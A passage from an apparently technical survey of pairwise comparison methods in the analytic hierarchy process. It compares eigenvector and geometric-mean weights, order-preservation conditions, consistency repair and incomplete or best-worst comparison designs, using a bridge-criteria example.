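The family said that condition is 3 times as important as size and size 3 times as important as neighbourhood, which implies that condition is 9 times as important as neighbourhood. But they also said that neighbourhood is 6 times as important as condition. The eigenvector method adds up the estimates of neighbourhood's weight from each answer, and this answer accounts for more than half of the total. In the geometric mean, the 6 is one of eight factors, so it has much less influence.

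### Axioms that single it out

Several mathematicians have looked for conditions that only one method satisfies. Csató (2017), in *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method*, recounts the earlier attempts. All of them require correctness, meaning the method returns the exact weights when the matrix is consistent. Nobody disputes this requirement, and the eigenvector method meets it too.

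Fichtner's 1984 proof adds three conditions. The order in which the analyst lists the objects must not matter, and the weights must change smoothly as the answers change. The third condition, power invariance, requires that raising every answer to the same power also raises the weights to that power. Only the geometric mean satisfies all four conditions. But in 1986 Fichtner replaced power invariance with a condition on rank order and proved that the eigenvector was then the only possible method. A defender of the eigenvector would therefore reject power invariance and accept that the order of the teams in a Formula One prize scheme can depend on the power the organisers choose.

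In 1987, Barzilai and two colleagues dropped both smoothness and power invariance. They instead required that merging several matrices into one and then calculating weights give the same result as calculating weights from each matrix and then combining them by the geometric mean. Ten years later, Barzilai replaced this with the requirement that each object's weight depend only on the answers in its own row. Saaty could not have accepted that, because the eigenvector is meant to take indirect comparisons into account. The weight of safety, for example, should also depend on how cost compares with speed. Csató, who favours the geometric mean, is uncomfortable with the condition too.

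Csató's own proof needs only correctness and one other condition, that multiplying the three answers around any cycle (X against Y, Y against Z, Z against X) by the same number should not change the weights. For example, if X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X in a tournament, all by the same margin, the results favour none of them. Making all three margins larger or smaller, or turning them into draws, should therefore not affect the final weights. These adjustments leave every row product unchanged, because each object in the cycle has one answer multiplied and another divided by the same number. Csató shows that a series of them can make any matrix consistent, and correctness then determines the weights.

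Eigenvector weights do not meet the condition. In his example, the first of four objects is 8 times as important as the fourth, and the objects in all other pairs are equally important. Adjusting one cycle by a factor of 2 lowers the first object's eigenvector weight from 42.7 to 39.4 per cent. Its geometric mean weight is 39.3 per cent both before and after the adjustment.

A defender of the eigenvector can reply that a cycle may come from one bad answer and two good ones, and then there is no reason to treat all three alike. Csató concedes this, but thinks treating them alike is reasonable when the analyst has no further information. He claims only that anyone who accepts his axioms has to use the geometric mean.

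### Other ways to be close

Other methods measure closeness to the expert's answers differently. Bozóki and Fülöp (2016), in *Efficient weight vectors from pairwise comparison matrices*, describe several, including least squares on the raw ratios, which minimises the sum of (a_ij − w_i/w_j)² over all entries. Large answers dominate this sum. If the weights imply 9 where the expert said 7, the squared error is 4, while the difference between the reciprocals, 1/9 and 1/7, adds only 0.001.

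Krivulin (2026), in *Application of log-Chebyshev approximation and tropical algebra to multicriteria problems*, instead minimises the largest error on the logarithmic scale. How small that error can be depends on the worst cycle. In the bridge matrix this is the triad of cost, speed and appearance, whose mismatch of 4.5 means that some ratio must be off by a factor of at least 4.5^(1/3), or about 1.65. Keeping every ratio within that factor fixes the proportions of those three weights but lets safety's weight vary widely, so the method has many solutions.

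| Method | Safety | Cost | Speed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | 51.6 | 26.3 | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Geometric mean | 53.1 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| Least squares on raw ratios | 54.6 | 23.8 | 13.7 | 7.9 |
| Log-Chebyshev, least weight on safety | 41.8 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
| Log-Chebyshev, most weight on safety | 64.1 | 19.4 | 10.7 | 5.9 |

Krivulin thinks several solutions are reasonable when the answers conflict, and reports the two with the most and least spread between the highest and lowest weights. These two solutions fairly represent one kind of uncertainty, but a city dividing a budget still has to choose one set of weights. With three objects, the eigenvector, geometric mean and log-Chebyshev methods give the same weights, because each distributes the mismatch equally over the three answers.

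The geometric mean is also sensitive to a single bad answer. If an expert comparing four objects gets one answer wrong by a factor of 4 and the rest right, the ratio of those two weights is off by a factor of 2. According to Csató, Bryson showed in 1995 that another optimisation method recovers the correct weights despite one such outlier. Minimising the absolute errors of the logarithms instead of their squares would also recover them in this example, because changing any weight to fit the bad answer would introduce errors in at least two good ones.

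Fichtner showed that the eigenvector also minimises a distance. However, Crawford and Williams pointed out that under his definition, no sequence of other matrices gets arbitrarily close to a given matrix, so the definition doesn't capture what people mean by closeness.

### How likely is it that cost really beats speed?

Because the geometric mean comes from a regression, standard statistical methods can also estimate how uncertain the weights are. In *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*, Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski (2026) use these estimates to calculate a probability for the order of each pair. They consider decisions in which the analyst already knows some of the weights, but the reasoning also applies when none are known.

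The GCI gives an estimated error variance of 0.25 for the bridge. With a full matrix, the standard error of the difference between two log weights is the square root of (2/n × this variance), or 0.36. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives t. The probability that the first criterion really outweighs the second is the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution, here with 3 degrees of freedom, is less than t.

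The log weights of safety and cost differ by 0.73, so t is 2.06 and the probability that safety outweighs cost is 93 per cent. The probability is 91 per cent for cost over speed, 90 per cent for speed over appearance, and about 98 per cent or more for the other three pairs. The engineer's ranking is fairly secure, but the ratios between the weights are uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of safety to cost runs from 0.67 to 6.4.

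Unlike CR, these probabilities reflect the gaps between the weights. In the paper's example, which has seven alternatives, the probability that the second outweighs the first is 99.5 per cent. The fifth and sixth have weights of 0.187 and 0.176, and the probability that they are in the right order is only 58 per cent.

Kułakowski and colleagues suggest treating such alternatives as tied and giving each the average of their weights. With a threshold of 75 per cent, they tie the fifth with the sixth and the second with the third. But the analyst knew the weights of the third and fifth from the start, so the procedure replaces known values with averages that include uncertain ones.

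The probabilities also assume independent errors. If the engineer has overstated safety by a factor of 1.5 in every comparison, safety is really only about 1.4 times as important as cost. The formula still gives a 93 per cent probability that safety ranks above cost, when it should be 79 per cent.

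## When the weights contradict the expert's answers

Suppose an expert says that A is 2, 3 and 4 times as important as B, C and D, that C is 1.5 times as important as B, that B is 2 times as important as D, and that C is 4/3 times as important as D. These answers put the objects in a clear order, A, C, B, D, and the consistency ratio is only about 0.03. Yet the eigenvector method gives B 20.1 per cent of the weight and C 19.9, so B ranks ahead of C although the expert judged C more important. The geometric mean method gives them equal weights.

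The example comes from *A Systemic Rebuttal to the Criticism of Using the Eigenvector* by Garuti Anderlini, Salomon and Spencer González, who think the reversal is harmless because the two weights are so close. That is fair if the weights are used to divide a budget, but less so if someone has to choose between B and C.

### A condition in two parts

The paper they were answering is Bana e Costa and Vansnick's *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, which appeared in 2008. It sets out a condition of order preservation, which has two parts:

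1. If the expert prefers one object to another, the first should have the larger weight.
2. If the expert's preference for i over j is stronger than the preference for k over l, then w_i/w_j should be larger than w_k/w_l.

The first part of the condition preserves the order of the objects, and the second preserves the order of the preferences by strength. The weights from a consistent matrix always satisfy both parts, because they reproduce every answer exactly. Bana e Costa and Vansnick ask that the weights satisfy the condition whenever some set of weights can.

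In their numerical example, an expert compares four objects and the CR is 0.05. The table shows the expert's answers, the ratios of the eigenvector weights, and the ratios of another set of weights, 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04.

| Comparison | Expert's answer | Eigenvector weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to fourth | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| Second to fourth | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Third to fourth | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
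| First to third | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| Second to third | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| First to second | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The eigenvector weights keep the order of the objects but break the second part of the condition. The expert prefers the third object to the fourth more strongly than the first to the third, but the ratio of the weights is 3.39 for the third to the fourth and 3.83 for the first to the third. The alternative weights put all six ratios in the right order but move four of them further from the expert's answers.

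Bana e Costa and Vansnick found the same fault in a matrix comparing the wealth of seven countries, which Saaty had used as evidence for his method. The judges rated the United States 4 times as wealthy as the Soviet Union and Japan 3 times as wealthy as France. The eigenvector weights give ratios of 1.86 and 2.37, which reverses the order, and they produce four more violations of this kind. Other weights avoid all five without changing any country's share by more than 1.7 percentage points.

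### Answers that no weights can satisfy

No set of weights for the bridge matrix can satisfy the condition. The engineer said that speed is 3 times as important as appearance and that cost is twice as important as appearance, so the second part of the condition requires speed to have a larger weight than cost. But the engineer also said that cost is 3 times as important as speed, so the first part requires cost to have the larger weight.

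Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, use a test that finds such conflicts before anyone calculates weights. For any weights, w_i/w_j is larger than w_k/w_l exactly when w_i/w_k is larger than w_j/w_l. The expert's answers must follow the same rule. If they break it anywhere, no weights can satisfy the condition.

Tu and colleagues also claim that weights exist whenever the answers pass the test, which is false for six or more objects. The answers can imply that the product of the weights of A and B is greater than that of C and D, which is greater than that of E and F, which is greater than that of A and B. Any two of these inequalities can hold together, so the answers can pass the test, but all three cannot.

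The CR does not detect these contradictions. The bridge matrix passes Saaty's test with a CR of 0.07. Bana e Costa and Vansnick give a matrix of five objects that no weights can satisfy, and its CR is 0.03, lower than in their three examples where suitable weights exist. Conversely, Tu and colleagues give a set of answers about five objects that is compatible with the condition even though its GCI is well above the limit.

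This is only a limited objection to the CR, which measures how large the errors are, because even a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal answers. But an analyst who wants to know whether the answers rank the items in a contradictory order has to check that separately.

When some violations are unavoidable, an analyst can still look for the weights with the fewest. Tu and colleagues simulated experts by raising exact ratios by up to 20 per cent and rounding them to Saaty's scale, with 1,000 matrices of each size. They counted violations of the second part, including ties that the weights failed to keep. With nine objects, which give 630 pairs of answers to check, the eigenvector weights had 74 violations on average and the geometric mean weights had 72. The fewest possible averaged 46.5, so about two thirds of the violations came from the answers, including the rounding, rather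 than the method.

Weights with the fewest violations can still be far from the expert's answers. In one of their examples, the expert says the first object is 9 times as important as the fourth, but a set of weights that satisfies the whole condition makes it 64 times as important. Their own method therefore has a second step, which chooses the weights closest to the answers among those with the fewest violations.

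### Does a direct answer deserve priority?

Korhonen (2008) replied in *Setting "Condition of Order Preservation" Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate* that the condition uses only the expert's direct answers. An inconsistent matrix contains indirect evidence about each pair, and the weights should reflect that too.

In the numerical example, the expert says that the third object is 5 times as important as the fourth. The indirect comparisons give 9.5/4, or 2.4, through the first object and 6.5/3, or 2.2, through the second. The geometric mean of the three values is 2.95. For the first object against the third, the direct answer is 4, the indirect values are 7.5 and 1.9, and the geometric mean is 3.85. Combining the direct and indirect comparisons therefore makes the preference for the first object over the third stronger than the preference for the third over the fourth, as the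 eigenvector weights do. Korhonen also showed that the geometric mean weights break the condition in the same three examples, so the fault is not limited to the eigenvector. Bana e Costa and Vansnick had already conceded that their criticism applies to any method that does not enforce the condition.

Korhonen is right that weights should not have to follow every direct answer. Otherwise there would be little point in asking more than n − 1 questions. In the wealth matrix, the direct answer for the ratio of the United States to the Soviet Union is 4, but the five indirect comparisons give ratios between 1.2 and 1.7. The eigenvector weights make the ratio 1.86, and Garuti Anderlini and colleagues point out that these weights came close to the countries' real output, so the direct answer was inaccurate.

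But indirect evidence can also be less reliable than direct evidence. In another of the disputed examples, which has five objects, the expert says that the first is 5 times as important as the fourth and the fourth 7 times as important as the fifth. The first should then be 35 times as important as the fifth, but the scale stops at 9, so the expert says 9. Working backwards through the first object, the analyst gets a ratio of only 9/5, or 1.8, for the fourth against the fifth, which reflects the limit of the scale and not the expert's opinion. When Korhonen replaced the three answers of 9, 9 and 8 for the fifth object with the 35, 28 and 14 that the other answers imply, the weights satisfied the condition.

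The condition is therefore more useful as a warning than as a rule. A violation shows that the direct and indirect evidence disagree, and the analyst has to ask the expert which to believe. The first part of the condition also deserves more weight than the second, because reversing the order of two objects can change a decision, while few decisions depend on whether America's lead over the Soviet Union exceeds Japan's lead over France.

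### When the order is safe

Kułakowski (2013), in *Notes on discrepancy in the pairwise comparisons method*, worked out when an analyst can be sure that there is no violation. Let F be the largest factor by which any ratio of weights differs from the expert's answer. If the expert says that i is a_ij times as important as j, then w_i/w_j is at least a_ij/F. Two guarantees follow:

- If a_ij is greater than F, then i has a larger weight than j.
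- If a_ij is more than F² times as large as a_kl, then w_i/w_j is larger than w_k/w_l.

For the bridge and the eigenvector weights, F is about 1.67. Every preference the engineer stated is at least 2, so the weights are guaranteed to rank the criteria in the engineer's order. F² is about 2.8, and only two pairs of answers differ by a factor that large, the 7 paired with each of the 2s. The eigenvector weights put 9 of the 13 pairs of unequal answers in the right order, so the second guarantee covers only two of those 9.

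An analyst can apply the guarantees before choosing weights by replacing F with 1/(1 − K), where K is Koczkodaj's index of the worst triad, but the guarantees then cover even fewer cases. Mazurek and Kułakowski simulated matrices with a CI below 0.10 in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation* (2019). The first guarantee covered 58 per cent of cases with three objects and 25 per cent with nine, and the second never covered more than 8 per cent.

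### Which orders do efficient weights allow?

Pareto efficient weights can also contradict the expert's answers. In their November 2026 paper, Furtado and Johnson studied all the Pareto efficient weights for a given matrix. They call order violations "rank reversals", a name other writers often use for changes in ranking after someone adds or removes an alternative.

Their description of the set builds on the arrow test, in which an arrow runs from i to j if w_i/w_j is at least a_ij. Weights are efficient exactly when the arrows contain a closed tour that visits every object once. Each possible tour therefore gives a block of efficient weights. For the bridge, one tour runs from safety to appearance, speed, cost and back to safety. The weights in its block satisfy four conditions:

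- Safety is at least 7 times appearance.
- Appearance is at least 1/3 of speed.
- Speed is at least 1/3 of cost.
- Cost is at least 1/2 of safety.

Multiplying the first three gives safety at least 7/9 of cost, and the last gives safety at most 2 times cost. Some efficient weights therefore put cost ahead of safety. The bridge has three such blocks:

| Tour | Pair whose order can change | Range of the ratio |
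|---|---|---|
| Safety, appearance, speed, cost | Safety to cost | 0.78 to 2 |
| Safety, cost, appearance, speed | Cost to speed | 0.67 to 2 |
| Safety, speed, cost, appearance | Speed to appearance | 0.67 to 1.75 |

Within each block, the other pairs keep the engineer's order, apart from possible ties. Efficient weights can produce only four of the 24 ways to rank four criteria without ties: the engineer's ranking and the three that swap one pair of neighbours. No efficient weights put appearance ahead of safety or cost, or speed ahead of safety.

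If the expert's answers contain no ties or circular triads, there are always weights with no order violations, and Furtado and Johnson proved that some of these weights are efficient. If there are circular triads, efficient weights can still have the fewest possible violations. To find such weights, the analyst takes the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers and sets the ratio of each object's weight to the next one's equal to the expert's answer for that pair. The expert must have preferred each object to the next one in this ranking, because otherwise swapping the two would remove a contradiction.

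For the bridge, this procedure gives the weights from the chain of safety, cost, speed and appearance. These weights keep the engineer's order, but so do the geometric mean weights, which fit the answers much better. With three or four objects, at most one violation is unavoidable. With five objects, up to three can be unavoidable, and with seven objects, up to seven.

Furtado and Johnson call a matrix uniformly ordered if every set of efficient weights ranks the objects in the same order. They proved that these are the only matrices for which no efficient weights have an order violation. In one example with four objects, each is 2 times as important as the next and 8 times as important as the one after that, and the first is 32 times as important as the last. These answers are inconsistent, but every set of efficient weights ranks the objects the same way.

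### How often the usual methods reverse a preference

Two simulations show how often the usual weights break the first part of the condition. Mazurek and Kułakowski started from true weights and multiplied the exact ratios by random errors. Furtado and Johnson filled in 50,000 matrices of each size at random. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose order the weights reversed.

| Objects | CI below 0.10: eigenvector | CI below 0.10: geometric mean | Random answers: eigenvector | Random answers: geometric mean |
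|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 34.0 | 30.7 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| 9 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 41.4 | 36.2 |

With fairly consistent answers, the two methods perform almost equally well, and the weights reverse about one preference in ten. Many of these reversals are probably between objects of nearly equal importance. With random answers, the geometric mean does better, but both methods get worse as the number of objects grows. For comparison, weights drawn at random would reverse half the pairs. Mazurek and Kułakowski also report that the second part of the condition held in about 96 per cent of cases when CI was below 0.10. That rate is probably too high, because their formula for the number of cases includes pairs of answers to which the condition does not apply.

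### How much a win counts on a space station

NASA asked astronauts to compare 20 capabilities for its planned lunar station, Gateway, by choosing the more important of each pair or declaring a tie. The analysts counted a win as 2 and a tie as 1. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) took the first six capabilities and raised the value of a win.

When a win is worth 2, the CR is 0.08 and the eigenvector method gives trash removal 16.3 per cent of the weight and a room table 16.2 per cent. When a win is worth 6, the table gets 14.7 per cent and trash removal 13.7 per cent. Their order reverses at a win value between 3 and 4, where the CR is about 0.2 or more. The geometric mean gives them equal weights whatever a win is worth.

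Mazurek and Calvo present this as a new kind of rank reversal, but Genest, Lapointe and Drury had shown the same effect in 1993 with a chess example. The NASA data add a practical case in which the matrix passes Saaty's test at 2, the value the analysts chose. At that value there is also an order violation that Mazurek and Calvo do not mention. The astronauts judged the table more important than trash removal, but the eigenvector weights rank trash removal above the table.

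## Revising inconsistent judgements and asking for fewer

When the answers in a matrix conflict, the obvious remedy is to ask the expert to reconsider them. Saaty suggested in 1977 either revising the estimates or collecting several matrices and using all of them to improve the weights. Most later work deals with revision. Experts rarely want to reconsider every answer, so the analyst has to decide which ones to ask about.

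### Which answer to ask about

Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*, used a procedure that builds on a later paper of Saaty's:

1. Calculate the weights and the consistency ratio (CR). If the CR is below 0.1, stop.
2. Divide each entry a_ij, including the reciprocals, by the ratio of the weights w_i/w_j. The answer with the largest result is the most inconsistent.
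3. Ask the expert whether to revise that answer. If the expert declines, ask about the next most inconsistent one.
4. After each revision, start again. Stop when the CR falls below 0.1 or the expert has declined to change anything.

The bridge matrix passes step 1 with a CR of 0.07, so the engineer would not be told about the conflict between cost, speed and appearance. If the analyst goes on to step 2 anyway, the three judgements almost tie. With the eigenvector weights, speed against appearance scores 1.670, cost against appearance 1.666 and cost against speed 1.617. With the geometric mean weights, cost against appearance narrowly ranks first.

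It is easier to see what is going on if we leave out one answer and work out what the others imply. The engineer said that cost is 2 times as important as appearance. The route through safety gives 3.5 and the route through speed gives 9. Their geometric mean is 5.6, almost three times the direct answer. If we put 5.6 in place of the 2, the geometric mean method gives weights of about 50, 31, 13 and 6 per cent. The other two answers in the triad look nearly as bad when we treat them the same way:

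| Answer left out | Engineer's answer | Implied by the other answers | Safety | Cost | Speed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 53.1 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| Cost to appearance | 2 | 5.6 | 50.2 | 31.3 | 13.0 | 5.6 |
| Speed to appearance | 3 | 1.1 | 53.6 | 25.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Cost to speed | 3 | 1.2 | 54.0 | 20.5 | 17.7 | 7.8 |

Any one of these replacements brings the CR below 0.03. The ranking of the criteria is the same each time, but the weight of cost ranges from about 20 to 31 per cent. The arithmetic points slightly to the comparison of cost against appearance as the mistake, but the margin is far too small to decide it. The analyst should therefore show the engineer all three answers and ask which one is wrong.

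### Warnings during the questions

An expert who has finished a long questionnaire may not remember why an early answer seemed right. In *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2020) also worry that experts change answers under pressure from the software, without learning why the answers conflict. The consistency ratio (CR) does not reliably catch a single bad conflict either. One of their matrices compares five objects and has a CR of 0.07. In it, an expert judges B to be twice as important as A and equal to E, which implies that A is half as important as E, but the expert judges A to be 4 times as important as E.

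Their algorithm checks each answer as the expert enters it:

1. If the question involves an object that the expert has not compared before, accept the answer. There are n − 1 such answers, which they call independent.
2. Otherwise, find a chain of independent answers that links the two objects, and multiply along it to get the implied ratio.
3. Accept the new answer if the implied ratio lies within a set percentage of it, called the tolerance.
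4. If it does not, let the expert choose between taking the implied ratio and keeping the new answer but changing the earlier ones. Show how such a change would affect the rest of the matrix.

Suppose the expert judges one object to be 2 times as important as a second and 6 times as important as a third, and then judges the second to be 5 times as important as the third. The first two judgements imply a ratio of 3. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, an answer of 5 requires an implied ratio between 4 and 6, so the program flags the answer. The expert can change the 5 to 3, or keep the 5 and raise the 6 to 8, which makes the implied ratio 4.

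Ishizaka and Siraj used simulations to choose the tolerance. They drew independent answers at random for three to nine objects, generated the remaining answers within a given tolerance, and calculated the CR of 5,000 matrices for each setting. Three quarters of the matrices had a CR below 0.1 when the tolerance was at most 63 per cent for three objects, 59 per cent for four and 55 per cent for nine. When the answer is 2, they suggest a tolerance of no more than 50 per cent, because a wider one would allow an implied ratio below 1, which reverses the preference.

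They acknowledge that the order of the questions matters. If the engineer starts by comparing safety with the other three criteria, the program accepts every answer except the one comparing cost with appearance. If the engineer starts with the comparisons that involve cost, the program accepts that answer and objects to the one comparing speed with appearance instead. The program checks the remaining answers against the independent ones, whether or not the independent ones are better.

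The tolerance's second weakness is that it treats an answer and its reciprocal differently. When the engineer says that cost is 2 times as important as appearance, the implied ratio of 3.5 is outside the accepted range of about 0.8 to 3.2. If the engineer instead enters 1/2 for appearance against cost, the implied ratio of 0.29 is inside the range of 0.2 to 0.8, and no warning appears. Limiting the mismatch, meaning the larger of the entered and implied ratios divided by the smaller, would avoid this. Ishizaka and Siraj left a trial with real experts to later work.

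### Letting a computer repair the matrix

Some methods don't involve the expert at all. Xu and Wei published one in 1999 that blends the matrix with a consistent one made from its own weights. With geometric mean weights, this is the nearest consistent matrix on the logarithmic scale. A simple version works like this:

1. Calculate the weights.
2. Replace every entry a_ij with a_ij^0.9 × (w_i/w_j)^0.1, which moves it a tenth of the way towards the ratio of the weights on a logarithmic scale.
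3. Recalculate the CR, and repeat until it is below 0.1.

The expert from earlier thinks that A is 5 times B and B is 5 times C, but has to enter 9 for A against C because the scale stops there, which gives a CR of 0.11. One round of blending changes the answers from 5, 5 and 9 to 4.83, 4.83 and 9.31, and lowers the CR to 0.09.

The weights, however, are still 0.74, 0.21 and 0.06. Blending shrinks all the logarithmic errors by the same proportion, so they still cancel in every row and the geometric means of the rows keep the same ratios. The geometric mean method therefore leads to the same decision, though eigenvector weights can shift slightly when there are more than three objects. Any matrix, even one filled in at random, will pass after enough rounds, so blending makes the CR useless as a warning.

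The alternative is to change as few answers as possible. Bozóki and colleagues stated this as an optimisation problem in 2015, according to *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*. For a small matrix, a computer can simply try the possibilities:

1. Treat one answer as blank and find the value for it that makes λmax as small as possible. Do this for each answer in turn.
2. If any of these replacements brings the CR below 0.1, make the one that lowers it most.
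3. If none does, try every pair of answers, then every set of three, and so on.

This keeps most of what the expert said, but it can change the wrong judgement. For the expert with 5, 5 and 9, replacing the 9 with 25 would remove all the inconsistency, and so would replacing either 5 with 1.8. The expert really thinks the ratio is 25, but a program that has to stay between 1 and 9 will lower one of the 5s instead. Lowering the first 5 to 4 is enough to pass the test, and the weights then become 0.71, 0.23 and 0.06. The expert's real opinions imply 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03, so the repaired matrix passes the test but is further from those opinions than the original.

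As Saaty warned, better consistency does not mean an answer closer to the truth. Ishizaka and Siraj object that automatic repair takes control of the judgements away from the person whose preferences they should represent. Automatic repair is easiest to justify in a large survey where nobody can go back to the respondents. Even then, the analyst could use the original matrix and report how inconsistent it is.

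### Do people recognise themselves in the repaired answers?

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) had eighteen graduate students compare five compact cars, both overall and for their looks. A program then removed the inconsistencies by goal programming, an optimisation technique that looks for consistent values as close as possible to the original answers, and produced a new ranking. According to Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, most of the students said in a questionnaire that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Linares concluded that removing intransitivities may not be worth the effort.

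Linares's experiment involved only eighteen students and one repair method, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Antoniades and Ishizaka cite it as showing that automatic correction made the rankings worse, but Linares claimed only that correction did not make them better. According to Ishizaka and Siraj, Gaul and Gastes found in 2012 that people preferred the weights from their own inconsistent matrices.

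Linares had suggested repeating the experiment with corrections that people made themselves. Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, did so with 62 participants and two problems. In one, people compared five ways of travelling to Gatwick airport, which is a matter of taste. In the other, they judged which of five British cities were closer to Portsmouth, and by how much, so the right answers were known. Anyone whose CR was 0.1 or higher went through the four-step procedure described above. They then saw three rankings, one from their original answers, one from their revised answers and one from goal programming, and chose the one that best represented their view without knowing how each was produced.

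| Ranking | Original answers | Revised by the participant | Repaired by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred for travel (39 people) | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Preferred for distances (34 people) | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Closest to the true distances (31 cases) | 18 | 6 | 7 |

For travel, the choices were spread as evenly as chance would predict. For distances, few people chose the computer's version, which was less accurate on average for Southampton than the original answers. Southampton's true share was 0.47, and its average share was 0.42 in the original answers and 0.34 in the computer's version. More people chose their revised ranking than their original one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the original ranking was more often the closest to the truth.

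Revision made every matrix more consistent but hardly changed the weights: Southampton's average share moved only from 0.423 to 0.419. Ishizaka and Antoniades therefore doubt that even interactive correction is worth the effort. That conclusion seems right for the average participant in a test with five objects. It applies less clearly to slips such as entering 7 for 1/7, which are rare but can change the weights a lot, and which an expert can correct as soon as someone points them out.

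### Leaving questions out on purpose

An analyst can also avoid some inconsistency by asking for fewer comparisons. As long as the remaining comparisons still connect all the objects, the usual methods extend naturally to the incomplete matrix. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* describes these extensions.

In **least squares on logarithms**, the analyst chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared logarithmic errors over the answers that exist, ignoring the blanks. This requires only solving a set of linear equations. If a single answer is missing, the weights imply a value for it equal to the geometric mean of the values obtained by going through each of the other objects, which gave the 5.6 for cost against appearance.

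The analyst fills in the missing comparisons with the values that make λmax as small as possible, then uses the eigenvector of the completed matrix as the priority weights. The survey calls this the eigenvalue optimal completion.

In 1987 Harker proposed filling each blank with the ratio of the weights that the method produces. In the row for cost, the missing entry is then the weight of cost divided by the weight of appearance. Multiplying it by the weight of appearance, as the eigenvector calculation does, gives the weight of cost. The analyst can therefore write 0 in the blank cell and add 1 to the diagonal entry of that row. The principal eigenvector of the new matrix gives the weights.

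When the comparison of cost with appearance is left blank, all three methods give the bridge criteria weights of 50, 31, 13 and 6 per cent. Least squares and minimising λmax always fill the blanks with the same values when there are four objects or fewer. With five objects the values can differ, but in the survey's example, which has one blank, they are close, at 0.171 and 0.180.

Missing answers can also produce order violations even when no answers contradict each other. In an example from the survey, an expert makes 11 of the 21 possible comparisons among seven objects. The preferences contain no cycle, and the analyst records them all with the same number. The expert prefers the first object to the second, but least squares gives the second a larger weight. This happens because, apart from the second object, the first beats only the two weakest objects, while the second beats two fairly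 strong ones, and the method assigns every win the same margin.

The survey recommends another way to fill the blanks, by minimizing the mismatch of the worst triad, then that of the next worst, and so on. When the preferences contain no cycles and are all given the same number, the resulting weights always agree with the expert's order.

### The best-worst method

Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method, from 2015, is a popular way to choose which questions to ask. The expert names the most important object (the best) and the least important (the worst), then compares the best with all the others and all the others with the worst. Each set has n − 1 comparisons, and both include the comparison of best with worst, so the total is 2n − 3. Ten objects need 17 questions instead of 45, and fifty need 97 instead of 1,225.

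Every object other than the best and the worst forms one triad with those two, so the analyst has n − 2 checks on the answers. No question compares two middle objects directly, so conflicts among them stay hidden. For the bridge, the method would omit one question, the comparison of cost with speed. The engineer's other five answers give the weights in the last row of the table near the start of this section, with cost at 20.5 per cent and speed at 17.7. Without that comparison, the analyst would not see the triad with the mismatch of 4.5, and the two triads that remain have mismatches of only about 1.7.

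The weights can also put a different object first from the one the expert named as best. Suppose the expert judges the best of six objects to be 2 times as important as each of the other five. Of the four objects that are neither best nor worst, the expert judges one to be 9 times as important as the worst and the other three to be 2 times as important. Least squares gives the object judged 9 times as important as the worst 27.8 per cent of the weight and the supposed best object 26.5 per cent. According to the survey, only 56 of the 134,217,728 ways to fill in a best-worst matrix for six objects with whole numbers from 2 to 9 produce such an order violation. It cannot happen if no answer is larger than the cube of the smallest, so answers from 2 to 8 never cause it.

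### A lower limit for fewer answers

The ordinary CR is too lenient for an incomplete matrix, because the analyst fills the blanks with the values that make the answers look as consistent as possible. To correct for this, Ágoston and Csató treated random incomplete matrices in the same way and recalculated the random index:

| Blank answers | 4 objects | 5 objects | 6 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.884 | 1.109 | 1.249 |
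| 1 | 0.583 | 0.925 | 1.128 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.739 | 1.007 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.557 | 0.883 |

They also give an approximation. With m blanks, the random index is roughly the value for a full matrix multiplied by

1 − 2m / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

A full matrix has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 more answers than it needs, and these serve as checks, so this is the share of the checks that remain. For the bridge, with the comparison of cost and appearance left blank, the CI is 0.019. Dividing it by the index for a full matrix gives a CR of 0.02, and dividing it by 0.583 gives 0.03.

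With these values, a program can track the CR while an expert is still answering. In the survey's example, someone compares six summer houses in 15 questions. With the ordinary index, the CR stays below 0.1 throughout. With the corrected index, it jumps after the seventh answer, which rates the second house 7 times as good as the fourth. The survey suggests reconsidering that answer. But multiplying along a chain of earlier answers gives 1/2 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 31.5, so even a 9, the top of the scale, would have been inconsistent with them. The problem may be the scale or one of the other answers.

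The random index also depends on the pattern of the blanks, as Ágoston and Csató later showed. With four objects and two blanks, it is 0.265 if the blanks have no object in common, so that the four answers form a ring, and 0.317 if they share an object. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* gives an example of a ring in which the first object is 2 times the second, the second 4 times the third, the third 2 times the fourth, and the first 5 times the fourth, although the other three answers imply 16. The CI is 0.028. Dividing by the general value of 0.306 gives a CR of 0.09, which passes, but dividing by 0.265 gives 0.11, which fails.

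For rings, the new limit changes whether 1,156 of the 83,521 possible matrices pass, or 1.4 per cent. The effect shrinks as the number of objects grows. Since the 0.1 rule is itself a convention, using the general value does little harm with a single expert. The refinement matters more in a survey that asks hundreds of people the same questions, because the error then always goes in the same direction.

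### What the missing answers cost

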